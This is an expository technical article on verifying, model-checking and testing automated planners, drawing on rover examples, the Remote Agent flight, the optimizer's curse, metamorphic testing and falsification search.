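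The methods for checking validity and refusals depend on a correct model, even if the programs themselves are perfect. If the model contains the earlier typing error about the charge a photograph uses, a replay program that reads the same file will accept the faulty plans, and a second search program will repeat the mistake. Measuring the charge a photograph uses on a real rover would reveal the error. A team with a thorough plan checker may therefore gain more from another week on the test ground than from a second checker.

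The quality check works for site A, where the heuristic's value at the start is 4. The six-action plan is at most two actions too long, so it passes, while the ten-action plan fails. For several sites, the heuristic may be far below the true cost, so the check would reject good plans. The team would then need a tighter lower bound on the cost or a looser requirement.

The method for the time limit also works only for a small number of sites. With fifteen sites, the same calculation gives about 23 minutes instead of 1.3 seconds.

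### How practitioners choose techniques

At the workshop behind the report by Farrell and colleagues, one group looked for a systematic way to match techniques to systems. They scored the workshop's case studies from 0 to 5 on ten criteria: openness of the environment, risk, expected change in the environment, software complexity, hardware complexity, perception complexity, regulation, uncertainty, human control, and how quickly a person would have to take over. All the systems scored 4 or 5 for risk and 2 or 3 for environmental change, but they differed widely in take-over time and in how strictly regulators oversee their sector.

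The group suggested drawing the scores as a profile and comparing it with a similar profile for each verification technique. The method is still a proposal, because the scores were the group's subjective judgments and the technique profiles have yet to be drawn up. The criteria are still useful as a checklist. For example, if no person can take over in time, the claim about a safe fallback needs especially strong evidence. If the environment changes often, a proof about the search program remains useful, but results about a particular map have to be redone.

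Most projects will need more than one technique. In one case study, a spacecraft has to choose a grasping point on a piece of debris and pull the debris in without a collision. Its engineers wrote 20 requirements in a restricted form of English with a precise logical meaning, including a claim about quality, which concerned choosing the best grasping point. They then combined proofs about a model with monitors that ran alongside the software and caught faults inserted on purpose. Tests on physical hardware also exposed limitations in cases where the requirements had seemed satisfied in simulation.

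Farrell and colleagues also describe a way to connect evidence about different components. Each component gets a specification of what it assumes and what it guarantees, and engineers verify the component with whatever technique suits it best. In the rover example, the perception software could guarantee that every boulder appears on the map. The planner would assume this and guarantee a route through clear cells, and the controller would assume such a route and guarantee that the wheels stay on it.

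The connection fails if the guarantees are weaker than the assumptions. If perception finds only 99% of boulders, the planner's assumption of a complete map is false, and a correct proof about the planner no longer shows that the rover will avoid every boulder. Farrell and colleagues regard the general problem of combining evidence as open. Engineers don't yet have an agreed way to turn a proof, a set of simulations and a record of monitoring into one level of confidence, or even to make sure that all three concern the same property.

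### What standards and regulators ask

Airborne software generally has to satisfy DO-178C, a standard published by RTCA in the United States and by EUROCAE in Europe as ED-12C. It grades software from level A to level E by how severe a failure would be, and requires more evidence at the higher levels. Developers have to trace requirements to code, derive tests from the requirements and measure coverage. The standard has no separate rules for search, so a planner has to meet the same objectives as an autopilot. Developers also have to verify data files that influence how a program behaves, which appear to include a planner's domain model.

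DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace some reviews and tests with mathematical analysis. The analysis method must be sound, meaning it never reports that a property holds when it doesn't, and developers must justify their assumptions. A proof that a search program returns only valid plans could count as evidence under these rules. Developers must still run some tests on the target hardware.

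ASTM F3269 instead uses runtime guards around a complex function to limit the damage it can do, so the standard can apply to a planner or an optimiser as well as to a neural network. Schumann and He described the 2017 edition as a first attempt at a standard for safely bounding the flight behaviour of an autonomous vehicle. A 2021 edition extended it from unmanned aircraft to aircraft systems in general.

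Newer work on AI in aviation has concentrated on machine learning. In 2019, SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee whose main product will be a standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft for products "Implementing AI". Slides from the same month by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a narrower title, for systems "Implemented with Machine Learning", and a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, listed ED-324 as still under development. The working group's EUROCAE page also uses the narrower title and lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026. Judging by that title, the standard will not cover a planner with no learned parts.

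The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also started with machine learning. It published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and EASA intends to extend them later to knowledge-based and other systems. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March, that EASA had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal for individual areas of aviation was still to come.

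EASA's guidance already covers more than its proposed rules. A new draft of its non-binding concept paper on AI, released in June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and operations with no human user present (EASA, 2026). An unofficial summary, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), explains that symbolic AI here means a reasoning engine that draws its own inferences from an explicit knowledge base, rather than a program in which someone has written out every rule. Assurance then focuses on whether that knowledge is correct and complete. A planner with a domain model seems to fit this description, but a trajectory optimiser that minimises a cost function is harder to classify.

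In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes that an AI-based tool used by an aviation organisation may not need qualification, the formal approval of a tool, if its outputs are fully and independently verified. A planner on the ground might avoid qualification this way if a separate program checked every plan. Full verification is demanding, however, because replaying the plans does not check the cases where the planner refuses to produce one.

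For road vehicles, two standards apply to planning whether or not it involves machine learning. One of them, ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design or specification is inadequate for the situation, such as when a planner produces a valid plan from an inadequate model. Developers have to look for hazardous scenarios, including ones they don't yet know about, and verify the planning algorithm as well as sensing and actuation.

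UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an autonomous product is acceptably safe. The argument must cover topics including planning, perception, prediction and machine learning. The standard doesn't prescribe a verification method or a pass mark. A developer could build the planning part of the argument from the six claims, but would then have to defend every assumption in the last column of the rover's table.

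## Checking the model and the objective

Cesta, Finzi and colleagues warn in *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system* (2010) that errors in the domain model can lead even a bug-free planner to produce plans that are correct for the model but useless in reality.

With an optimising planner, the model's errors don't cancel out, even if they are small and too high about as often as too low. The planner looks for the candidate with the lowest predicted cost, and that prediction can be low either because the true cost is low or because the model understates it.

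### Why optimisation favours errors

Suppose ten routes lead from the rover to a new site, and each takes 12 units of charge. The model estimates the charge needed at 13, 11, 12, 14, 10, 12, 13, 11, 12 and 12 units. These estimates are right on average, but the planner picks the fifth route because it has the lowest estimate, which is 2 units too low. If the battery holds 11 units, the rover sets off and runs out of charge when it needs one more unit to reach the site.

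These numbers aren't unusual. If each estimate is independently off by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 units with equal probability, at least one of the ten routes has an error of −2 in 89% of cases (1 − 0.8¹⁰). On average, the chosen route uses 1.9 units more than its estimate. With three routes the average is 1.2 units, and with one it is zero.

Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). If three options are equally good and their estimates have normally distributed errors, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The shortfall is smaller when the options' true values differ. It drops to 0.54 if neighbouring values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 if they are three apart. These two figures come from *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007) and replace the 0.22 and 0.00 that a faulty simulation model had produced.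 Planners often face nearly equal options, since a grid has many routes of the same length between two cells.

The article *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* discusses a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. If all the estimates are equally uncertain and start from the same expectation, the correction doesn't change their order. The rover would still choose the fifth route, but it would estimate using nearly 12 units and might decide not to go.

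*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how the effect grows with the number of candidates. If N candidates hardly differ in reality and their scores have independent normal errors of standard deviation σ, the chosen one looks better than it is by about σ√(2 log N). That is about 4σ for the 9,000 candidates the paper's planner scores per plan.

Jia and colleagues also measured the problem on simulated robots. The planner used a learned model to predict the outcome of each candidate, and scored the candidate by how close that outcome came to a picture of the goal. On a set of robot-arm tasks called Metaworld, the score separated successes from failures well when they computed it from the real outcomes (0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but it was close to chance, at 0.54, when they computed it from predicted outcomes. A search four times larger did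 not improve the real outcomes on these tasks. The model did not cause every failure, however. In a block-pushing task, the planner failed 20 times, and in 17 of those cases it never tried a known solution that would have scored better by its own measure.

*CriticJEPA* (2026) reports a similar result for a simulated maze, where extra rounds of optimisation improved the predicted score more than the executed result. But harder optimisation doesn't always widen this gap. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) reports that every planner was too optimistic by nearly the same amount, with no evidence that the gradient-based planner exploited the model more than random sampling did.

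The harm also depends on where the planner searches. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) compares two planners on the same faulty models, all of which had passed an acceptance check. One planner's candidates reached a distant region where the models were wrong, and its loss was about 1 on the paper's scale. The other rarely searched there and lost almost nothing. A team that switches planners may therefore need to recheck a model that worked well with the previous one.

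Removing every such error is unrealistic. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if one policy (a rule for choosing actions) scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable for large sets of policies, unless the policies rank in exactly the same order in the model as in reality, or all score equally in one of the two. An exploitable error may still be harmless. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which the errors stay below a chosen tolerance.

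### Searching the model for a bad plan

To model-check a domain model before any planner uses it, engineers state a property that every plan should have. If the model checker finds a sequence of actions that violates that property, engineers use this counterexample to decide whether to change the model or the property.

In *Automated Testing of Planning Models*, Havelund, Groce and colleagues (2008) demonstrated this on a small model of a rover that drills, charges its battery and transmits its results. To obtain a plan, they used the model checker Spin to try to prove that no sequence of actions ends in a transmission, so any counterexample was a plan.

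1. Spin returned a plan that transmitted before any drilling. The model didn't require the data buffer to be full, so they added this condition.
2. Spin then found no plan at all. The rover started with 75 units of power, gained 25 by charging, and needed 70 for drilling and 30 for transmission. That left 0, but the model required at least 10. They raised the starting level to 85 and the battery's capacity to 110.
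3. Spin now returned an acceptable plan. When they asked for a transmission without earlier drilling, it found none.

The second change, giving the model a larger battery, lets the planner find a plan, but on a real mission the rover can carry out that plan only if its battery is that large.

Havelund and colleagues also translated the model that the planner Aspen used aboard the Earth Observer 1 satellite. The model had over 100 activities and about 7,300 lines. Its designers worried that one activity might read from the data recorder while another wrote to it. Spin explored 2.5 billion states in 8 hours on eight processors and found no such conflict. The search covered only part of the state space, and the translation left out durations and real numbers, so it could not reveal faults that depend on exact timing. By comparison, testers could inspect only about 100 plans by hand.

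### Counterexamples no planner would return

A model checker explores all the behaviour the model allows, including behaviour that serves no purpose. Suppose the property is that the example rover never has an empty battery away from the charging station. Starting at (1,1) with 20 units, the rover can drive to (1,2) and then back and forth between (1,2) and (1,3) until the battery is empty. This sequence violates the property, but a planner given the goal of photographing site A would never return it, because the sequence contains no photograph.

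Such false alarms waste time and can lead engineers to damage the model. For example, an engineer might stop the rover from driving back and forth by forbidding it to enter any cell twice. But the boulders leave cell (1,2) as the only route between the charging station and the rest of the map, so the rover could never return to charge.

*Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) reports a false alarm of this kind in *Model Checking Artificial Intelligence Based Planners* (Smith, Holzmann and colleagues, 2005). The goal was to schedule five activities that each produced data, using a buffer that held four blocks. In the counterexample, both activities that empty the buffer were scheduled at the start, when it was already empty, so there was no room later for the fifth block. Shrinah and Eder argue that no sound planner would return this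 sequence, because it misses the goal. The counterexample may still be useful to a team whose planner never backtracks, since such a planner could get stuck in the same way.

Their remedy, goal-constrained verification, has the model checker search only for sequences that violate the property p and also reach the goal g. In logical notation, it tries to refute ¬(F ¬p ∧ F g), where F means "at some point". The engineers also add a condition to every action so that nothing can happen after the goal is reached. If the search is exhaustive and finds no such sequence, every plan for that goal satisfies p.

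They tested this on Cave Diving, a standard planning problem in which a diver uses one oxygen tank for every swim and every photograph. The goal is to photograph location L1 and return to the surface. The property to check is that the diver never drowns. The diver counts as drowned when underwater away from the entrance with no full tank within reach.

| What the tools searched for | What they found | Why a planner would not return it |
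|---|---|---|
| A drowned diver | Prepare one tank, enter the water, swim to L1 | It includes no photograph |
| A drowned diver and a photograph | Prepare two tanks, enter the water, swim to L1, take the photograph | The full goal requires a return to the surface |
| A drowned diver and the full goal, with actions still allowed afterwards (Spin only) | Prepare four tanks, complete the mission, dive again and run out of oxygen | A planner stops at the goal |
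| A drowned diver and the full goal, with no actions afterwards | Nothing | – |

The clean result in the last row depends heavily on the goal. A drowned diver can't surface, so a plan that ends at the surface can't include drowning. If an operator left the return to the surface out of the goal, a planner could produce the sequence in the second row. Shrinah and Eder regard such a goal as illegal, but someone has to enforce that rule.

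They also exclude plans with unnecessary steps from their definition of a valid counterexample, and limit the method to planners that never produce such plans. However, stopping at the goal doesn't remove detours on the way there. The modified model still allows the example rover to waste 14 moves, photograph site A and finish with an empty battery, so an engineer may have to recognise the detour and discard the counterexample.

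Each result covers one goal and one starting state. The example rover has 31 possible sets of sites to photograph and 2,058 starting states, each a combination of free cell and battery level, so covering every case would take 63,798 checks. That is feasible for such a small model, but with fifteen sites the number rises to over 67 million.

Shrinah and Eder measured how much searching the method required on artificial models with about a million states, using Spin and the planner MIPS-XXL. When an error came before the goal, the new method visited more states than an ordinary check because it had to continue from the error to the goal. When the error came after the goal, the method searched exhaustively to confirm that no plan contained it, while an ordinary check stopped at the false alarm. In models without errors, Spin visited fewer states with the new method because it could ignore everything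 after the goal. MIPS-XXL visited more once the goal was more than three steps away, because encoding the property made its model larger.

### MrSPOCK and GRAVITAS

MrSPOCK is a planner that drafts long-term schedules for Mars Express, a European Space Agency orbiter. It places scientific observations near the orbit's closest point to Mars, maintenance near the farthest, and communication where a ground station is visible. Cesta and colleagues wrote a translator that converts MrSPOCK's model into input for two model checkers, NuSMV and UPPAAL, in minutes rather than weeks. Engineers can then check properties of the model, such as whether every observation leads to a transmission to Earth. They can also check a finished plan by running it alongside the model with an observer, a component that enters an error state when the plan and the model conflict.

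Checking the plans exposed a serious fault. Maintenance windows have to be two to five orbits apart, but MrSPOCK's optimiser could produce plans that broke this rule. The domain model's designers had left the rule to the solver's code, so checking the model alone could not have shown whether the solver enforced it. The team fixed the fault by changing some of the optimiser's parameters.

In *GRAVITAS*, Bride, Dong and colleagues (2019) present a framework for an autonomous underwater vehicle. They use the model checker PAT, rather than a separate solver, to find high-level plans, so the plans come from the verified model. They verified that no plan in their example makes the vehicle hit an obstacle, run out of battery or surface within 3 units of a hostile vessel.

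The battery result depends on the accuracy of the energy figures in the model. In a simulated mission, the first survey used 23,284 units of energy instead of the expected 14,400 because of a strong current. GRAVITAS detected the difference and replanned with one fewer survey area. Before a move, the published code compares the remaining energy with the distance to travel, not with the energy needed to travel it. If a metre took two units, the check would allow a 100-metre trip with only 100 units left, although the trip needs 200. The model that Bride and colleagues verified may differ from the published code, but the example shows why someone should read a model even after a tool has verified it.

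Using the model checker as a planner also takes a lot of computing time. On the vehicle's processor, choosing the order, entry points and exit points took 3.2 seconds for three survey areas and 291 seconds for five. Bride and colleagues did not verify the translation into rudder movements.

### Objectives that miss the purpose

An accurate model doesn't help if the planner pursues the wrong goal. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes harms that the objective omits from harms that it includes but the model underestimates. A plan that stays within its modelled cost limit may still cause either kind of harm. A limit on average cost also allows a few very bad outcomes.

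The drilling rover's first plan is a simple case of a wrong objective. The plan achieved a transmission, as requested, but the rover had no results to send. Bride and colleagues describe another case, in which the reward for visiting a location is smaller than the penalty for the energy used, so the planner scores best by visiting no locations.

Objectives learned from people can fail less visibly. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studied a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer. One author compared 300 pairs of short clips, marking the better clip or "can't tell", and a small neural network learned a score from these judgments. The planner started from a policy that was copied from demonstrations and opened the drawer in all 10 runs. At each step, the planner tried 256 variations and favoured those with high scores.

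When the search strongly favoured high scores, the arm failed to open the drawer in all 20 runs. It pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle, and its true return fell to 216, compared with 898 for the copied policy. The fault was in the learned score, not the search. When Bakshi and Bose replaced the learned score with the true reward, the same search opened the drawer every time and raised the return to 1,090.

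The usual accuracy test did not reveal the problem, because the score agreed with 97% of the human judgments set aside for testing. The problem probably arose because the labeller couldn't rank 55 of the 300 pairs, and the planner needed the order of close pairs like these. The drawer opened in 6 of 10 runs when all 300 pairs were in their true order, but never when only the 245 decided pairs were. Some tasks were unaffected, and harder search helped in one that involved opening a window.

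Bakshi and Bose also prove that if a planner executes the best-scoring of N plans, that plan's real gain over an average candidate is at least its gain in score minus σ√(N−1), where σ is the spread of the scoring errors. For 256 candidates, √(N−1) is about 16, compared with a factor of 3.3 in the formula for independent errors. The larger factor covers the worst case, in which the error is concentrated on the selected plan.

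### What helps, and how far

It helps to have someone write the requirements without looking at the domain model. Checking against those requirements can then catch a missing rule, like the one about MrSPOCK's maintenance windows. The Remote Agent team likewise tested plans against a separate set of requirements. This applies equally if a language model wrote the domain model. But the writer can only include what they think of, and may share a false belief with the modeller. For example, if both think a photograph uses no charge, the check won't reveal the error.

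Expert review can catch a plan that satisfies every written rule but makes no sense. Spin's plan to transmit before drilling met the stated requirements, so a person had to notice the problem. However, Cesta and colleagues describe manual checking as slow, expensive and error-prone. Reviewers also need to be independent. Bakshi and Bose tried to limit the drawer planner's search according to how far its score could be trusted, which they measured by having a person rank 100 pairs of the planner's candidate plans. When the person who had trained the score ranked them, the drawer opened in 5 of 10 runs. When the other author ranked them, the planner barely searched, and the drawer opened in all 10.

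Comparing the model with a simulator or operating data tests it more directly, but the choice of cases matters. A team that measured the ten routes from the earlier example at random would find an average error of zero. To find the problem, it has to measure the routes the planner chooses. Bakshi and Bose did something similar when they used half of their 500 labels on the planner's own behaviour, which raised the return on the drawer task from 504 to 834 with hard search. A simulator can also contain the same mistake as the model, especially if the same people built both.

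Operating data can also go out of date. After the strong current in the first survey, GRAVITAS raised its energy estimates to 162% of their original level. The current then returned to normal, and the second survey used 17,411 units instead of the 27,216 predicted.

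## Testing a planner

Even with an accurate model, a planner may return a plan that breaks the model's rules, or search until the deadline and return nothing. To test for these failures, testers need to choose problems to give the planner and have a procedure, called an oracle, for deciding whether each result is correct. Most problems have many correct plans, so the oracle can't just compare the output with one expected answer.

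The Remote Agent planner ran aboard NASA's Deep Space 1 in May 1999, and its team documented the testing in unusual detail. The spacecraft would carry out each plan without anyone on the ground approving it first, so evidence that the planner worked had to come from tests.

### Twenty parameters and 289 cases

Smith and colleagues described every test problem with 20 parameters, including the plan's start time, the condition of the camera, the number of images per asteroid, the length of the spacecraft's turns and the random seed. They picked only a few values for each parameter, but these still allowed more than ten billion combinations, and the team could handle about ten cases per working day.

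They therefore used all-pairs selection. This method picks a small set of tests in which every value of each parameter occurs at least once with every value of each other parameter. If the example rover has three parameters with two values each, four tests are enough instead of eight:

| Test | Battery | Starting cell | Random seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | Charging station | 1 |
| 2 | Full | Far corner | 2 |
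| 3 | Half full | Charging station | 2 |
| 4 | Half full | Far corner | 1 |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of their values. But the set never combines a half-full battery, the far corner and seed 2, so it would miss a bug that occurs only when all three are present.

All-pairs sets stay small because each test covers many pairs at once. Twenty parameters form 190 pairs, and with three values each, they have 190 × 9 = 1,710 pairwise value combinations to cover. A random test has a 1 in 9 chance of covering any particular one, so N random tests leave 1,710 × (8/9)ᴺ uncovered on average. At N = 64 this average drops below one, so some set of 64 tests must cover all 1,710. With 40 parameters the same calculation gives 76 tests. Doubling the parameters therefore adds only 12 tests, while the number of combinations of all the parameters rises from 3.5 billion to about 10¹⁹. Well-designed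 sets are even smaller, and Smith and colleagues cite a result that the size is proportional to (v/2) log₂ k for k parameters with v values each.

When an all-pairs test fails, it is hard to tell why, because each test differs from a normal problem in many ways at once. The team therefore added an all-values set, which starts from a problem the planner is known to solve and changes one parameter at a time. If one of these cases fails, the changed value is the likely cause. There were 126 all-pairs cases and 119 all-values cases.

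A full cycle of 289 test cases, including tests of the planner's interfaces, took about six work-weeks. Running the cases took half a day of the testers' time. They spent three weeks updating and debugging the cases and tools, mostly because the model or the interfaces had changed, and another week and a half reviewing the results.

### Two oracles

One trivial oracle passed a test case if the planner returned a plan within the time limit. The other checked whether the plan was correct. *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles* (Feather and Smith, 1999) describes how this second oracle loaded each plan into a database and queried it. A program translated more than 200 constraints from the domain model into queries, for example that an idle period must follow every period of thrust. These queries tested whether each plan satisfied the model. The separate requirements that spacecraft engineers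 had reviewed went into the same database, to catch errors in the model itself.

The checker's language could express more than the planner's, which was restricted to constraints the search could handle. Modellers sometimes had to split one natural rule into several awkward ones for the planner. In the database, they could write the original rule as a single query and check whether plans made with the split rules still obeyed it.

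The checker also listed which constraints each plan had exercised. A plan that never fires the engine satisfies every rule about thrust, so its passing is no evidence that the planner handles those rules correctly.

The time-limit oracle could detect a time-out, but not whether a plan existed or where the search had gone wrong. Analysts had to look for excessive backtracking in the search record or compare it with the record of a similar case that had worked. This took 8 to 10 working days per cycle, compared with 2 or 3 for incorrect plans, where the oracle identified the faulty part.

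### What the tests caught and missed

| Type of bug | Found by all-values tests | Added by all-pairs tests | Found in other ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 |
| Interfaces | 25 | 3 | 24 |
| Planning engine | 22 | 5 | 30 |

The two sets together caught 88% of the bugs in the first two rows but only half of the interface and engine bugs. These percentages cover only the bugs the team knew about, and the number it missed is unknown. The simple all-values tests caught most of the bugs that were found. All-pairs tests helped most with time-outs, probably because a time-out often results from several constraints interacting.

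Neither set found the bug mentioned earlier that depended on three durations. All-pairs selection doesn't guarantee that any particular combination of three values will be tested, and it can only combine the values that testers give it. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard et al., 1999) reports that the testers had assumed turns took at most 20 minutes, but real turns could take over an hour.

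In March 1999, two months before the flight, the mission's managers asked for changes that forced the team to compress a six-day scenario into two days. The longer scenario had slack between activities, so the planner rarely needed to backtrack. The shorter one required backtracking, and the planner sometimes kept searching until time ran out. Problems found outside the formal tests that year led to 22 change requests, most about time-outs.

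By then the team was reluctant to fix bugs, because every fix changed software that had already gone through several rounds of testing. A review board rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, including 6 of the last 10. The alternative was to leave a bug in place and design the scenario to avoid triggering it.

The team froze the model and code and focused on one input, the time at which the planner might have to replan. They used their knowledge of the model to identify 25 start times at which the structure of the plan would change, and wrote 88 tests at, near and between those times. The tests revealed two more bugs. They also showed that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of all possible start times, and the team prepared a procedure for that case.

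The same approach works for the rover with two sites left, whose optimal plan depends on its battery level. Testing levels 9, 10, 11, 14 and 15 covers both sides of every change in the plan, including the plan with a charging stop in the middle, which testing levels 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 would miss. Finding the boundaries is difficult. On Deep Space 1, experts found them by hand for a single input.

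### The fault in flight

The planner worked in flight, but its first search alarmed the team because it followed a different course from the one seen on the ground. The file of asteroid goals on the spacecraft turned out to differ from the one on the test bed, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem, though it still produced a correct plan.

The next morning, the Remote Agent failed to switch off the ion engine as planned because two threads in the executive, the component that carries out plans, were each waiting for the other. Nayak and colleagues report that this had never happened on the ground, despite thousands of opportunities. The team stopped the experiment with about 70% of its objectives met, prepared a six-hour scenario overnight and achieved the rest that Friday. The mission's managers decided against sending a patch, because it had not been tested enough.

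Havelund, Lowry and colleagues had found a similar error two years earlier, in 1997, when they used the model checker Spin on another part of the executive (*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*). A process checked whether anything had changed and, if not, went to sleep until the next signal. A signal that arrived after the check but before the sleep went unnoticed. Tests rarely hit such a short gap, whereas a model checker tries every order in which the steps can occur. Building the model took about 12 work-weeks and checking it took one. The error that stopped the executive in flight had the same pattern, and more than 300 hours of system testing had missed it.

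### What 289 passes would show

Suppose a planner fails on each problem with probability p, independently of the others. It then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when n = 289 and p = 1.03%. A tester who sees no failures in 289 random trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit is 3/n, so lowering the limit to one failure in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. At ten trials per working day, that is more than a year of work.

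The Remote Agent cases don't support even the 1% limit. The calculation assumes that testers draw problems at random from those the planner will meet in operation, the software stays the same, and the oracle catches every failure. Smith and colleagues deliberately chose extreme values, many of their cases were nearly identical to the baseline, and the software changed after every cycle. They acknowledge having no objective measure of the planner's reliability.

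Choosing cases was still sensible, because random tests are poor at finding rare failures. A planner that fails at 0.5% of start times has a 23% chance of passing tests at 289 random start times. The 88 boundary tests also gave an estimate of the failure rate, probably because the plan keeps the same structure between two boundaries, so one test can represent the whole interval. The accuracy of that estimate depends on the analysis that located the boundaries. A team with enough computing time could use chosen cases to find bugs, freeze the software and then draw a new random sample to estimate how often it fails.

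### Measuring coverage of a planning model

Since code coverage reveals little about a planner, Smith and colleagues proposed measures based on the domain model. Constraint coverage measures how many of the model's constraints the test plans have used, and with which values. Goal-interaction coverage concerns competing goals. If two kinds of goal both need power, testers should include cases where several goals of one kind exceed the supply, cases where several of the other kind do, and cases where a mixture does.

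In the rover example, battery levels 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 exercise all three actions, so counting actions would show full coverage. Goal interaction is more informative here because both photographs draw on the same battery. Testers would look at levels with enough charge for either site but not both. These include 11 to 14, where the missing plan is.

Interpreting a planner's test results may be harder than keeping the number of tests manageable. Smith and colleagues estimated that 140 parameters could describe any mission with up to three goals of each type, and that all-pairs selection would need only 175 cases with three values per parameter. But many of these cases would contain impossible goals. When the planner finds no plan, someone has to work out whether it has a bug or no plan exists, and in general that is at least as hard as planning.

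To compare test methods, Smith and colleagues suggested inserting faults into a planner on purpose and counting how many each method finds. Araujo, Mousavi and Varshosaz (2022), in *Testing, Validation, and Verification of Robotic and Autonomous Systems*, reviewed 195 studies and found that many had no rigorous measure of how well their method worked. They also found very little evidence of use in industry.

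### Testing without knowing the right answer

Metamorphic testing compares a planner's answers to related problems, so the tester doesn't need to know the lowest possible cost. For example, removing a boulder from a map can't raise the lowest possible cost, because any plan that worked on the original map still works. If the planner returns a higher-cost plan for the new map, that plan isn't optimal.

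Another relation uses starting points. The cheapest plan from one cell can't cost more than driving to a second cell and following the cheapest plan from there. Take the faulty heuristic from the first section, which was too high at cell (3,3) and made the planner return ten actions for site A instead of six. The follow-up tests give:

| Second cell | Cost of driving there | Cost of the planner's plan from there | Total | Result for the ten-action plan |
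|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) | 1 | 9 | 10 | Passes |
| (2,3) | 3 | 7 | 10 | Passes |
| (3,3) | 4 | 2 | 6 | Fails |

The first two tests pass because the bug affects both plans equally. Only the test that starts at the faulty cell exposes it, so the choice of follow-up test matters. *Mutation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Optimality in AI Planning* (Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues, 2024) uses mutation testing, a technique based on small deliberate changes, to select the states most likely to reveal a plan that isn't optimal.

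Learned policies pose the same problem. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* explains that deciding whether a policy acts suboptimally in a given state is as hard as optimal planning. Its oracles avoid this by comparing how the policy does from two states, one of which is easier to solve. If the policy does worse from the easier one, it has a bug there.

Planners for groups of robots have become a popular target for testing. *MET-MAPF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues) defined ten relations that such a planner should satisfy, and its tests found violations that testers would miss if they only checked whether the robots completed the mission. *Metamorphic Fuzzing for Multi-Agent Path Finding Algorithms* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) altered maps and robot positions together to test four recent planners. With 100 robots on maps of 128 by 128 cells, it found more than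 400 cases per planner in which the result was over 25% worse than it should have been. It also found 37 problems that the planner LaCAM* could not solve in 30 seconds.

Not all of these findings are bugs, since some fast planners don't promise optimal plans. The findings are still useful to a project whose requirements limit how much worse than optimal a plan may be. *Metamorphic Testing of an Autonomous Delivery Robots Scheduler* (2024) applied the approach in industry, to Panasonic's scheduler for a fleet of delivery robots in Fujisawa, Japan.

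### Using search to find failures

Testers can also use a search algorithm to look for problems on which the system fails, a method called falsification. The tester gives each simulated run a score for how close it came to failure, such as the smallest distance between a car and an obstacle, and the search tries inputs that should lower the score.

*Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main approaches. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of how the score depends on the input and uses it to choose the next test. Genetic algorithms are another option. Other methods build a failure step by step by adding disturbances during the run. One of these, adaptive stress testing, was developed for the aircraft system ACAS X. It uses tree search or reinforcement learning to choose the disturbances and gives more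 likely ones a higher reward, so that engineers see plausible failures first.

Elimelech and colleagues tested a simulated car that steers along a winding track using a laser scanner and a neural network. The task was to place three obstacles so that the car would crash. Their method keeps a tree of obstacle layouts, each stored with the car's simulated run:

1. Pick a layout from the tree. In 80% of rounds this is the one where the car came closest to a collision. In the others it is the one nearest to a randomly drawn layout, so that the search keeps exploring.
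2. Move some of its obstacles a little.
3. Find the moment when the car's scanner would first register the change, and repeat the simulation only from there.
4. Stop if the car crashes. Otherwise add the new layout to the tree and continue.

Steps 1 and 2 follow RRT, the motion-planning algorithm from the first section, except that the tree grows through layouts instead of positions. The team made 20 attempts with each method on tracks of three lengths. The table gives the average number of control steps each method simulated before a crash, and the average number of layouts it tried on the longest track.

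| Method | Short track | Medium track | Long track | Layouts on the long track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random layouts | 3,009 | 11,564 | 21,726 | 240 |
| Genetic algorithm | 3,457 | 12,586 | 19,357 | 211 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 2,199 | 7,901 | 14,411 | 156 |
| RRT, comparing layouts only | 1,766 | 4,703 | 7,518 | 110 |
| RRT, also comparing the car's runs | 2,397 | 4,524 | 8,250 | 120 |

On the long track, the better RRT version needed about a third as much simulation as random testing, partly because it tried fewer layouts and partly because it reused the beginning of earlier runs. The genetic algorithm did worse than random testing on the two shorter tracks. Elimelech and colleagues don't claim that their method always performs best, and the experiment covers only one controller, a neural network, in one simple simulator. The method treats the controller as a black box, so it could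 test a planner in the same way.

Random testing also shows how common crashes are, an advantage that isn't in the table. If it takes 240 random layouts on average to cause a crash, then roughly 0.4% of layouts do so. The guided methods find a crash sooner but don't provide this estimate. Random testing is also hard to beat when failures are frequent. *Search Based Testing* describes a tool that searches for obstacle layouts that expose errors in motion planners. The tool was about as accurate as people checking by hand and much faster, but random testing did similarly well.

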